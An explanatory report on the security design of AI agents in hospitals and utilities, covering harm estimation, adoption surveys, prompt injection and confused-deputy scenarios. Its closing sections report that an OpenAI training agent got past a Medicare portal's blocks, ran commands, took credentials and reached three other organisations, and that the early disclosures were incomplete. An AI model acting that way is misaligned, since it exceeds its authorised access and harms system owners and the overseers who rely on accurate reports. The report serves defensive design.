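# AI agents in medical care and critical infrastructure: why the security of essential services depends on agent design

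## What AI agents are and how hospitals and utilities use them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a record search, a prescription order or a grid simulation. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies are starting to connect agents to the systems they depend on. Such an agent can harm a patient or interrupt a service if an attacker misleads it, if it makes a mistake, or if it carries out a legitimate task in a way its owners would not have allowed. How much harm it can do depends a good deal on the design of the software around the model.

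### The cycle and its parts

An agent works in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four stages: the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do next, acts, and updates its memory with what happened. It repeats these stages until it meets a stopping condition.

A hypothetical hospital group has 200,000 patient records and an agent that handles 400 medication-renewal requests a day. A patient writes through the group's website that her blood-pressure tablets run out on Friday. The agent's model processes her message and calls the record-search tool, which returns a medication list showing lisinopril. People who take this drug need an occasional blood test for potassium and kidney function, so the model calls another tool for her laboratory results and finds that her latest test is two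 years old. It could now prepare the usual 90-day renewal, prepare a 30-day one and ask her to book a test, or pass the request to a nurse. Nobody wrote a rule for her case, so the model chooses. It makes another tool call to carry out its choice, the tool's reply is added to the model's input, and the cycle continues.

The model produces text in an agreed format, naming a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads that text and runs the tool, so the model never accesses the record directly. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) formally defines an agent as A = (π, M, T, V, E): the model π, a memory M, tools T, verifiers V and the environment E. At step t, the agent takes an observation oₜ from the environment and retrieves relevant memory mₜ. The model then draws a proposed action from a probability distribution π(· | oₜ, mₜ). The verifiers check the proposal, and only an action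 that passes goes to a tool. The tool changes the environment, the agent updates its memory, and step t + 1 starts from there.

Because the model draws its action from a probability distribution, the same request can lead to different actions on different days, and one successful trial is little evidence that the next will succeed. A hospital can use ordinary software to check each action the model proposes before it is carried out. The software could, for example, refuse every opioid renewal. A check like this, outside the model, is called an action gate.

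An agent has short-term memory, the running text of the current task, and long-term memory, the notes it stores and retrieves in later tasks. Xu's formula does not include permissions, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies, lists them among an agent's key attributes. Permissions determine what a tool call can do. Depending on the credentials, the same model using the same record search can open only the chart of the patient who wrote in or all 200,000 charts.

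A person reads a chatbot's text and decides whether to act on it. If the chatbot gets a dose wrong, a nurse has at least a chance to notice before a patient takes it. An agent's output goes to a tool, so a wrong dose may already have been entered as an order by the time a person sees it.

Fixed automation also acts without a person, but its designers wrote out every branch beforehand. A hospital could automatically renew a prescription if the drug is on an approved list, the last visit was within twelve months and the dose has not changed. Engineers can list and test every path through that rule. But the rule would miss a patient's message saying that she has been taking two tablets a day instead of one, which a language model would probably catch. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents can put together new sequences of actions and adjust their tactics as they go. This flexibility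 is the reason to use an agent, but it is also why nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and why an error early in a long task can carry through to later steps.

### In a hospital: records and orders

A hospital's central system is the electronic health record (EHR), where staff enter orders and keep patients' diagnoses, allergies, medication lists, test results, clinicians' notes and usually addresses and insurance details. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of US hospitals had a certified EHR in 2024, up from 9% in 2008, as did 91% of physicians.

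Far fewer people in a hospital may write an order than may read a chart, because an order directs others to act, such as a pharmacist to dispense a drug or a nurse to give an injection. In the United States, medication orders generally require a licensed prescriber, which means a physician or, within limits that vary by state, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Other staff can often prepare an order, or enter one under a protocol that a physician has approved, but a prescriber remains responsible for it. The EHR enforces these differences through user accounts. A medical assistant's account might let her fill in a renewal and leave it for a physician to sign from his own account. An agent also has to work through an account, and which account it uses determines whether it can issue an order or only draft one.

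Vendors already sell agents that work inside the electronic health record (EHR). *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that lets hospital nurses search the record by voice, produces summaries and enters bedside observations in the chart. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) warns that agents with wide access to health records, billing and communications could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

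The invented renewal agent can search records, read medication lists and test results, and send messages to patients and staff. The hospital group has not yet decided whether the agent may send a prescription to the pharmacy itself or only prepare one for a prescriber to sign. Public opinion leans towards requiring the signature. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 17% were open to AI ordering prescription refills on its own, 53% were open to it if a person did a final review, and 21% did not want AI to do it at all. Ordering a refill is also a smaller step than renewing a prescription, because a refill draws on a prescription that is still valid, while a renewal is a new prescription.

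### In a utility: the levels of the Purdue model

A utility runs a business network and operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Engineers commonly organize both with the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels from the devices on the equipment up to the business network. In an electrical substation, for example, a sensor measures the current in a line (level 0). A local controller reads the sensor and can open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second (level 1). A supervisory system collects these readings and shows them to an operator (level 2).

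In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training predictive models and for spotting unusual readings |
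| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Predictive models pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Models forecast maintenance needs and give operators recommendations |
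| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business and corporate IT | LLMs and agents improve workflows; AI analyses OT and IT data together to detect threats and set priorities |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from its OT network. Part of the reason is that control systems often have strict timing requirements, which an AI system may be too slow to meet. A wrong answer at the bottom of the hierarchy also moves equipment directly, while one in a planning office has to pass through several people before it can affect equipment.

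In a hypothetical regional grid control room, an agent reads breaker positions, line loadings, planned outages and the weather forecast, and uses a simulation tool to predict how changes would affect power flow. It then proposes switching (opening or closing breakers to reroute power) and changes in generation, such as raising one plant's output by 40 megawatts. An operator reads the proposal and issues the commands. This most closely matches the level 3 use in the guidance, recommendations to operators. But an LLM used this way is closer to the breakers than LLMs usually are. They normally run on the business network and work on data coming up from the equipment, while this one's output travels down towards it. Al-Refai and colleagues include power systems among the four engineering fields whose agents they survey, so the example is not far-fetched. If the operator accepted proposals without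 checking them, the agent would effectively be controlling the grid.

### Security, safety and three terms for attacks and permissions

Security specialists describe what they protect by three properties of information and the systems that hold it.

- *Confidentiality* means that only people with a right to information can read it. In a hospital, a patient's HIV status stays with those who treat her. On the grid, an outsider cannot obtain the diagrams that show which substations matter most.
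- *Integrity* means that information is correct and that nobody has altered it without authority. Methotrexate for arthritis is a weekly drug, and a record that someone has changed to a daily dose can kill. In a control room, a false signal that a breaker is open may lead an operator to treat a live line as dead.
- *Availability* means that the information or system is there when people need it. A nurse can open the medication list at three in the morning, and grid operators still see line loadings during a storm.

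Functional safety means protecting people and equipment from physical harm when a control system fails, whatever the cause. Stealing a substation's diagrams is a security breach, but it causes no immediate physical harm. A stuck sensor that shows a transformer as cool while it overheats is a safety problem, even with no attacker involved. The grid agent could also fail without an attacker, for example by proposing to close a breaker onto a line where a crew is working. Security measures can also make a system less safe. A console that locks after three wrong passwords to keep intruders out may also lock out the operator in an emergency.

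Prompt injection is text placed in what an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a message to the renewal agent might contain an ordinary request followed by a line telling the agent to attach another patient's medication list to its reply. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose malicious prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

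A trusted program becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its own rights on their behalf. In a scenario from the same guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. The logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job, so the organisation discovers the attack late. Prompt injection can produce a confused deputy, but so can a plain request from a colleague who lacks the necessary rights.

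Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the current task. On a given day, the hypothetical renewal agent needs the charts of at most 400 requesting patients, out of the 200,000 charts the hospital group holds. An account that can open all of them at any hour breaks the rule, even if the agent never misuses it. Anyone who takes control of the agent could also open every chart.

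### How widely health systems and utilities use agents

The most direct figures on AI agents in US health care come from a survey published in September 2026. Imprivata, which commissioned it, sells access-management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The research firm Vanson Bourne polled 250 US healthcare leaders who oversee identity security, AI strategy or both. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*, 28% said their organisation had already deployed agents, 44% reported pilots or proof-of-concept projects, and another 21% expected to deploy within a year.

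The 72% in that headline is the share of respondents who said that deployment without formal IT approval happens occasionally, or "at least sometimes" in the wording of *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). The figure covers AI tools as well as agents, and a hospital where one department once switched on a note-taking program would count the same as a hospital with no approval process. Respondents also estimated that agents take part in about a third of clinical operational workflows, which is hard to reconcile with only 28% having deployed any, unless many of them use the word "agent" loosely. Imprivata also sells the kind of control that its findings make look urgent. These problems don't make the figures false, but the figures are better evidence that approval is inconsistent than of how many unapproved agents exist.

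Other surveys give widely different figures for agent use. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators reported at least one live agentic workflow, nearly twice Imprivata's share. The market-research firm chose its panel deliberately and cautions that the results are not national adoption rates. Semperis, another security vendor, asked a narrower question. About 29% of its healthcare respondents use agents to handle security-related help-desk tickets, and 60% plan to within a year, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*.

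Independent national data cover hospitals' use of AI in general, rather than agents specifically. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, based on answers from 2,203 nonfederal acute care hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% used generative AI in 2024 and a further 24.7% planned to within a year. Predictive AI, an older technology, was more common in 2024. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals used it within their electronic health records that year, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI estimates, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and staff decide what to do. Because the 81% includes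 such tools, it is only a rough upper limit on the share of hospitals using agents in 2025, and the actual share was probably well below it.

Clinicians mostly use AI for help with writing. More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI at work, chiefly for documentation and summaries. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026, which also found that documentation tools were the most common purchase, at 52% of organisations. These figures don't separate agents that can issue orders from software that only drafts notes, which is the breakdown a hospital considering a renewal agent would most want.

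Public information on the adoption of AI agents is even more limited for energy and water than for hospitals. CISA gives example uses by level but does not count the utilities that have adopted them. ASD's ACSC states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, also without giving a figure. Al-Refai and colleagues write more cautiously that engineers increasingly propose agents for critical systems. A utility considering a grid agent has no survey comparable to the hospital ones that shows how many other utilities already use one.

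## Estimating the harm when an agent fails

A hospital or utility should estimate how much harm an agent could do before it chooses a design, because the estimate shows which permissions are too dangerous to grant and how much checking is worth paying for. Expected harm is the frequency of a failure multiplied by its severity. The frequency depends on the particular agent, and its owner can learn it only from tests and incident records. Severity is easier to judge in advance because cyberattacks have already interrupted many of the same services and exposed the same kinds of data, though those attacks don't show how often an agent would fail.

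The estimate begins with what the agent can reach. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker could read, change or stop after taking over one component, and the term also applies when a component fails on its own. If the hypothetical renewal agent stops, 400 requests a day pile up. If it acts wrongly, patients get the wrong drug, dose or quantity. If it leaks data, it could expose all 200,000 records, depending on the account it uses.

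### Loss of service

The best measurements of what happens when a hospital loses its computers come from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of US attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to an earlier draft of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), the database lists 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

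To estimate an attack's effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were already in an attacked hospital when the attack began with patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. That comparison alone would mislead, because the patients in a hospital on any given day include many with long stays, who are sicker than average. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that were not attacked, and subtracted that difference from the first. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the effect of the attack as long as hospitals could not anticipate it and change which patients they admitted.

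Neprash and colleagues report in their paper's appendix that, among patients who were in the hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points, against an average rate of 3.74%. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked later, gave a rise of 1.40 points on 3.64%. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. The standard error of the first estimate implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. The paper's earlier draft, which used a broader comparison group, found a rise of only 0.77 points, at the edge of statistical significance. All the estimates show an increase, but its size is quite uncertain, so it is safer to rely on the finding that deaths rose than on the estimate that they rose by a third.

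The attacks were also fairly short. Attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the surrounding region hardly changed, which means nearby hospitals took in nearly everyone the attacked hospital could not.

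It is less clear whether the neighbouring hospitals' own patients suffered. Neprash and colleagues found no increase in deaths among people already in those hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken by ambulance to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Both findings can be true, because a crowded emergency department matters much more to someone in cardiac arrest than to someone already in a ward bed. However, the second finding concerns a single attack and probably few patients.

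Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with Reddit posts, and catalogued 316 harms to patients. They identify two groups at particular risk. The first needs treatment within minutes or hours, for example after a stroke. The second depends on digital systems for routine care and can deteriorate quickly without it. This group includes people who rely on prescriptions outside hospital. One patient with asthma wrote that "breathing burns" after a cyberattack had cut off access to medicines. People with migraine could not get their usual treatment, and some psychiatric patients reported new side effects after clinicians switched them to another drug. Clinicians on the team screened the posts for relevance but could not examine the patients. The catalogue is therefore a good guide to the kinds of harm a renewal service could cause by stopping, but not to how often they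 would occur.

An attack on a supplier can spread further than one on a hospital. The London pathology provider Synnovis runs laboratory tests that hospitals and family doctors depend on. Straw and colleagues report that the 2024 attack on it led to 170 incidents of patient harm, through cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death. Doctors often cannot operate safely without blood results, even when the hospital's own records and other systems are intact.

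Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance checks, prescriptions, claims and payments. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three US patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. On February 21, 2024, a ransomware group disabled many of the company's systems. When the association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in the second week of March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% reported financial losses. Of the hospitals that used workarounds, 81% called them only somewhat successful and 11% called them unsuccessful, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2024). Two-thirds of hospitals said that switching to a competing service was difficult or very difficult.

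The association represents hospitals, which wanted financial relief at the time, and it asked them whether patient care had suffered but did not measure how badly. Its survey is therefore better evidence of the outage's reach than of the harm it caused. In the survey, 60% of hospitals said they would need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working again. Staff would have to enter the paper records, resubmit the claims and chase the missing payments. An estimate of harm that counts only the hours when an agent is offline would omit this work.

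A utility can lose equipment as well as computers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, reported a destructive attack on Polish energy sites that involved both information technology and industrial devices. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cite this attack in *PLCBench* as a reason to study physical effects. IT staff can often restore a wiped server from a backup, but a technician may have to travel to the site to replace a field controller that no longer starts. The Polish case shows that destructive attacks can reach industrial devices, but not how large a loss another utility should expect. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents, which Zhou and colleagues call an emerging threat to industrial control systems.

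The mortality figures apply most closely to an agent whose failure could bring down the whole EHR, such as one with an administrator's account, because ransomware can disable a hospital's records, scans and telephones together. None of these outages predicts what would happen if the hypothetical renewal agent failed. If an agent that only handles renewals stops, requests will queue, and the harm will depend on how many patients are about to run out of tablets and whether staff can process 400 requests a day by hand.

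### Wrong data and wrong actions

Ransomware makes systems unavailable, so research on it contains much less about systems that keep working but give wrong answers. The closest evidence is about the workarounds staff used during outages. In the studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who had lost their chemotherapy software reconstructed doses from memory, and laboratories received more specimens with the wrong names or case numbers. If staff missed a drug allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

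The allergy finding matters most for an agent because it shows how an error persists. Once a chart lists "no known allergies", later readers have no reason to ask again. If the renewal agent entered a wrong dose in the medication list, the pharmacist, the next physician and the agent itself at the next renewal would all start from that dose. An outage is obvious as soon as a nurse tries to log in, but a wrong entry looks the same as a right one and may go unnoticed until a patient falls ill.

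Utilities face a similar problem with measurements and alarms. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when the production process changes, and that false alarms can lead to unnecessary shutdowns or distract operators into making mistakes. If the hypothetical grid agent raised a false alarm, an operator might disconnect a healthy line and cause the interruption the alarm was meant to prevent.

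To estimate this kind of harm, a hospital first calculates the number of wrong actions by multiplying the number of actions per day by the share that are wrong and by the number of days before someone notices. It then estimates what share of those wrong actions would injure a person. This share varies enormously. A 90-day renewal that should have been for 30 days may do no harm, while a single prescription for the wrong strength of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. It makes sense to do the calculation separately for each group of drugs, because an average over all renewals would hide the risk from the few that can be fatal.

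### Disclosure of data

The Change Healthcare attack also exposed the personal information of about 192.7 million people, the largest health data breach in the United States up to that time, according to NTD's *Hack at UnitedHealth’s Tech Unit Impacted 192.7 Million People*. The count took well over a year. The company's first official report, in July 2024, listed 500 people, which is the minimum for a public listing according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. The final count still includes some people twice because their names were spelled in different ways, TechTarget reports. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, put the cost of responding to the whole attack at $2.4 billion.

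The number of records exposed is only a rough measure of harm. Straw and colleagues describe attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network, a US hospital group, and published photographs of breast cancer patients undressed from the waist up. In Finland, a hacker obtained notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. Both breaches were far smaller than Change Healthcare's, but they probably harmed the people affected much more than the loss of an insurance number would have.

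The renewal agent's records would also be sensitive. A medication list can reveal that someone has HIV, schizophrenia or an opioid addiction, even if the agent never opens a clinician's notes. Least privilege would limit a leak to that day's 400 patients, making the worst case 500 times smaller without any improvement in the AI model.

A data leak at a utility can lead to physical damage. CISA points out that when a company gathers its operational data in one place to train or run a model, an attacker who steals that data can plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The grid agent's inputs, which include line loadings and planned outages, would show an attacker when the network has the least spare capacity.

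### Four features that raise the stakes

The same error can do much more harm in one service than in another, largely because the time available to correct it differs. A wrong prescription renewal can take a day or more to reach the patient, and a pharmacist may stop it on the way. If an operator in a grid control room accepts a bad switching proposal, power moves immediately to other lines. If one of those lines overloads, automatic protection may disconnect it before anyone has worked out what went wrong, which shifts its load to other lines. CISA adds that recovery from an AI fault can be slow because engineers may struggle to find out why the model gave its answer, and operators who have relied on it may have lost some of their skill at running the equipment by hand.

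Services also depend on one another. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes Change Healthcare as a single point of failure for thousands of providers and pharmacies. A hospital that had never bought anything from the company could still be affected if its patients' pharmacy or insurer had. Nearby hospitals depend on one another too. Only 3.7% of the 4,531 US hospitals in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* suffered an attack between 2016 and 2021, but 23.5% of the country's hospital regions contained at least one of those hospitals. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that the distance and travel time to the closest unattacked hospital were four to seven times greater for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones.

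Some effects are permanent. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it cannot take back a photograph posted online or a drug that a patient has already absorbed. Cancer patients who missed radiotherapy during the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service faced a risk that their tumours would regrow between sessions, and repairing the machines did not undo the delay. This matters for design because an "undo" function reverses the computer entry but not its physical effects, so cancelling a prescription does not help once the patient has taken the tablet.

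Finally, many parts of a system can fail at once from one shared cause, such as the same faulty model running at many sites. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ransomware has already caused such failures. In the data of McGlave and colleagues, one attack hit 11 hospitals and another hit 22. An AI model makes these failures easier to cause, because a vendor can send the same update to every customer overnight.

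Common causes are dangerous partly because they also disable the services that would normally take on the extra work. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the 2017 attack, but total activity across England did not change significantly. Uninfected hospitals kept working, and in the US attacks, too, other hospitals had spare capacity to absorb patients. If every hospital in a region ran the same renewal agent and a bad update broke it, each would have its own backlog and none could take on its neighbours'. The US mortality estimates come from attacks that left other hospitals running, so they could understate the harm from a failure across a whole region.

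A shared cause also weakens checks that look independent. If two unrelated checkers each miss one wrong renewal in 100, together they miss about one in 10,000. But if the second checker is another copy of the same model and tends to miss the same errors, together they may still miss close to one in 100, and the second check would add almost nothing.

### Counting wrong renewals

The invented renewal case shows how much these features matter. If the agent handles *n* requests a day, gets a share *p* of them wrong, and nobody notices for *d* days, the number of wrong renewals is *n* × *p* × *d*. With 400 requests a day, 0.5% of them wrong and ten days undetected, that is 400 × 0.005 × 10 = 20. If a shared fault affects every request, for example because an update makes the agent misread the dose field, *p* becomes 1 and the result is 4,000.

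| Days until staff notice | 0.5% of requests wrong | A fault in every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 60 | 12,000 |

Halving the everyday error rate would save ten patients from a wrong renewal over the ten days. Noticing the errors after five days instead of ten would save the same number and might be cheaper. For the shared fault, the everyday error rate hardly matters. If an update broke an agent that was 99.9% accurate in trials and nobody noticed for ten days, the agent would still produce 4,000 wrong renewals. A check that caught the fault on the first day would prevent 3,600 of them. Average accuracy, the figure a vendor is most likely to advertise, describes the model on ordinary days and leaves out detection time and shared causes.

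A fault in every request should at least be easy to find. A pharmacist who reviewed 20 random renewals each day would see it on the first morning, provided that she compared them with a reliable record. Scattered errors at a rate of 0.5% are harder to catch, because the same review would find only one wrong renewal every ten days on average. A fault that affects only one drug, accounting for 3% of requests, falls between these two cases. It would produce 12 wrong renewals a day, and the pharmacist would have a little over a 45% chance of seeing one on any given day. A hospital that estimates only the best and worst cases would miss this intermediate one, even though software faults often affect only one type of case.

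Only some wrong renewals would make a patient ill. If we assume, for illustration, that one in 50 would, then over ten days the everyday errors would injure fewer than one person and the shared fault about 80. If ten hospital groups of the same size used the same model, the shared fault would injure about 800.

### The cost of doing without the agent

Refusing to use an agent can also cause harm. If patients suffer when a cyberattack delays their medicines, they also suffer when a staff shortage does. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that in English hospitals, better staffing was associated with lower mortality, and crowded wards with higher mortality. These are correlations, and hospitals with more staff may differ in other ways. McGlave and colleagues cite stronger evidence from nursing strikes, during which deaths and readmissions rose sharply, but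 they also cite a study of clinics in Senegal that found no decline in quality at busy times. Extra staff time seems to save lives in some settings, but none of this research tests whether an agent would free up that time.

The hospital group can make its own rough estimate. If each renewal takes a member of staff five minutes, 400 a day take about 33 hours, the work of four or more people. The group should then find out what those people would do instead and how long patients now wait. Speeding up renewals would help much more if they now take a week, so that some patients go without tablets, than if they are already answered within a day.

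The comparison should also include human error. Suppose the staff get 1% of renewals wrong and the agent would get 0.5% wrong. The agent would then prevent two wrong renewals a day, or 730 a year, but a single shared fault that lasted ten days would cancel out more than five years of that benefit. Staff rarely all start making the same mistake at once, so the existing service has some protection against common-cause failure that its average error rate does not reflect. Replacing staff with the agent is worthwhile only if the hospital can detect shared faults quickly or keep them from reaching patients.

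A utility has less evidence to work with. CISA lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs among the possible benefits of AI in operational technology but doesn't estimate their size. For the hypothetical grid agent, the utility could measure how long its operators now take to plan a switching sequence after a fault and how many customers are without power in the meantime. If the operators usually have a safe plan in five minutes and the crew needs an hour to reach the line, a faster plan would shorten few outages, and even a small chance of a bad proposal might outweigh that benefit.

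## Learning from incidents involving AI agents

Past cyberattacks help a hospital or utility judge how severe a failure could be, but to learn how AI agents go wrong, it has to study incidents involving agents. Few of these have detailed public accounts. In the best documented ones, agents that an AI company was training or testing got into other organisations' systems over the internet. A service can therefore be exposed to agents even if it has never deployed one.

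### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers looked up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files behind the site. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

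OpenAI apologised and gave its own account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the details. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. To teach the model to find and interpret public information, OpenAI gave it research questions like those users might ask. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had live internet access but no account on the portal, and it was supposed to answer from published statistics.

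Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the agent's search for the figure, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States).

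The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said these blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent got around the blocks, ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. It also searched source code and technical information for the spending figure. The agent was carrying out a legitimate task by means that OpenAI had not authorised, and nobody had misled it or asked it to break in.

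When OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, it found that they had also accessed data at three other Australian organisations.

| Organisation | What the agents did, by OpenAI's account | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands, wrote files | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to query a reporting system | Reporting configuration, aggregate survey statistics |
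| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through the public crime-mapping tool | Application configuration, operational jobs and logs, website metadata |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Queried chart data, and tried to bypass access controls without success | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public already |

OpenAI says that the agents did not access any individual's records at the four organisations. The government says the same about Medicare. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and Marles said that the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. These statements are easy to believe because the portal held only aggregate data. Patients were protected because their records were stored elsewhere, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent would have stopped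 if it had come across patient files.

Other details are less certain because the first accounts changed. OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A stolen credential may open other systems, although Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Marles at first described the agents' contact with the other three websites as entirely normal, but OpenAI's later statement included the exposed key in Victoria and the failed attempts to bypass access controls. A hospital that receives a first notice like this should assume it may be incomplete and change any password the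 agent could have reached.

The incident caused a minor service interruption. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, so researchers had to get their figures elsewhere.

Either OpenAI or Services Australia could have prevented the breach with a fairly simple design choice. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives its agents stored copies of web pages. An agent that reads a stored copy cannot run commands on the original server, and this task needed only published figures. Services Australia could have kept the public totals on a separate server with no internal files. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, asked for the old portal's data to be moved to the government's current open-data site. Using a separate server protects more, because it also works against agents from companies that have not changed their training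 environments.

### The 83 days before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach. The company itself did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs only after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days.

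On 10 September at 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Staff began validating the report the following Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to Gallagher, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later.

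OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He promised that in future the company would notify an affected organisation without waiting until OpenAI fully understood what had happened. The company was also reviewing agent tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

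Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if one interacts with the internet in a way it should not. He said this had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case, reported by the company itself, but two days is much faster than 83. If the breach was as recent as the alert, the new precautions shortened the delay but did not keep the agent out.

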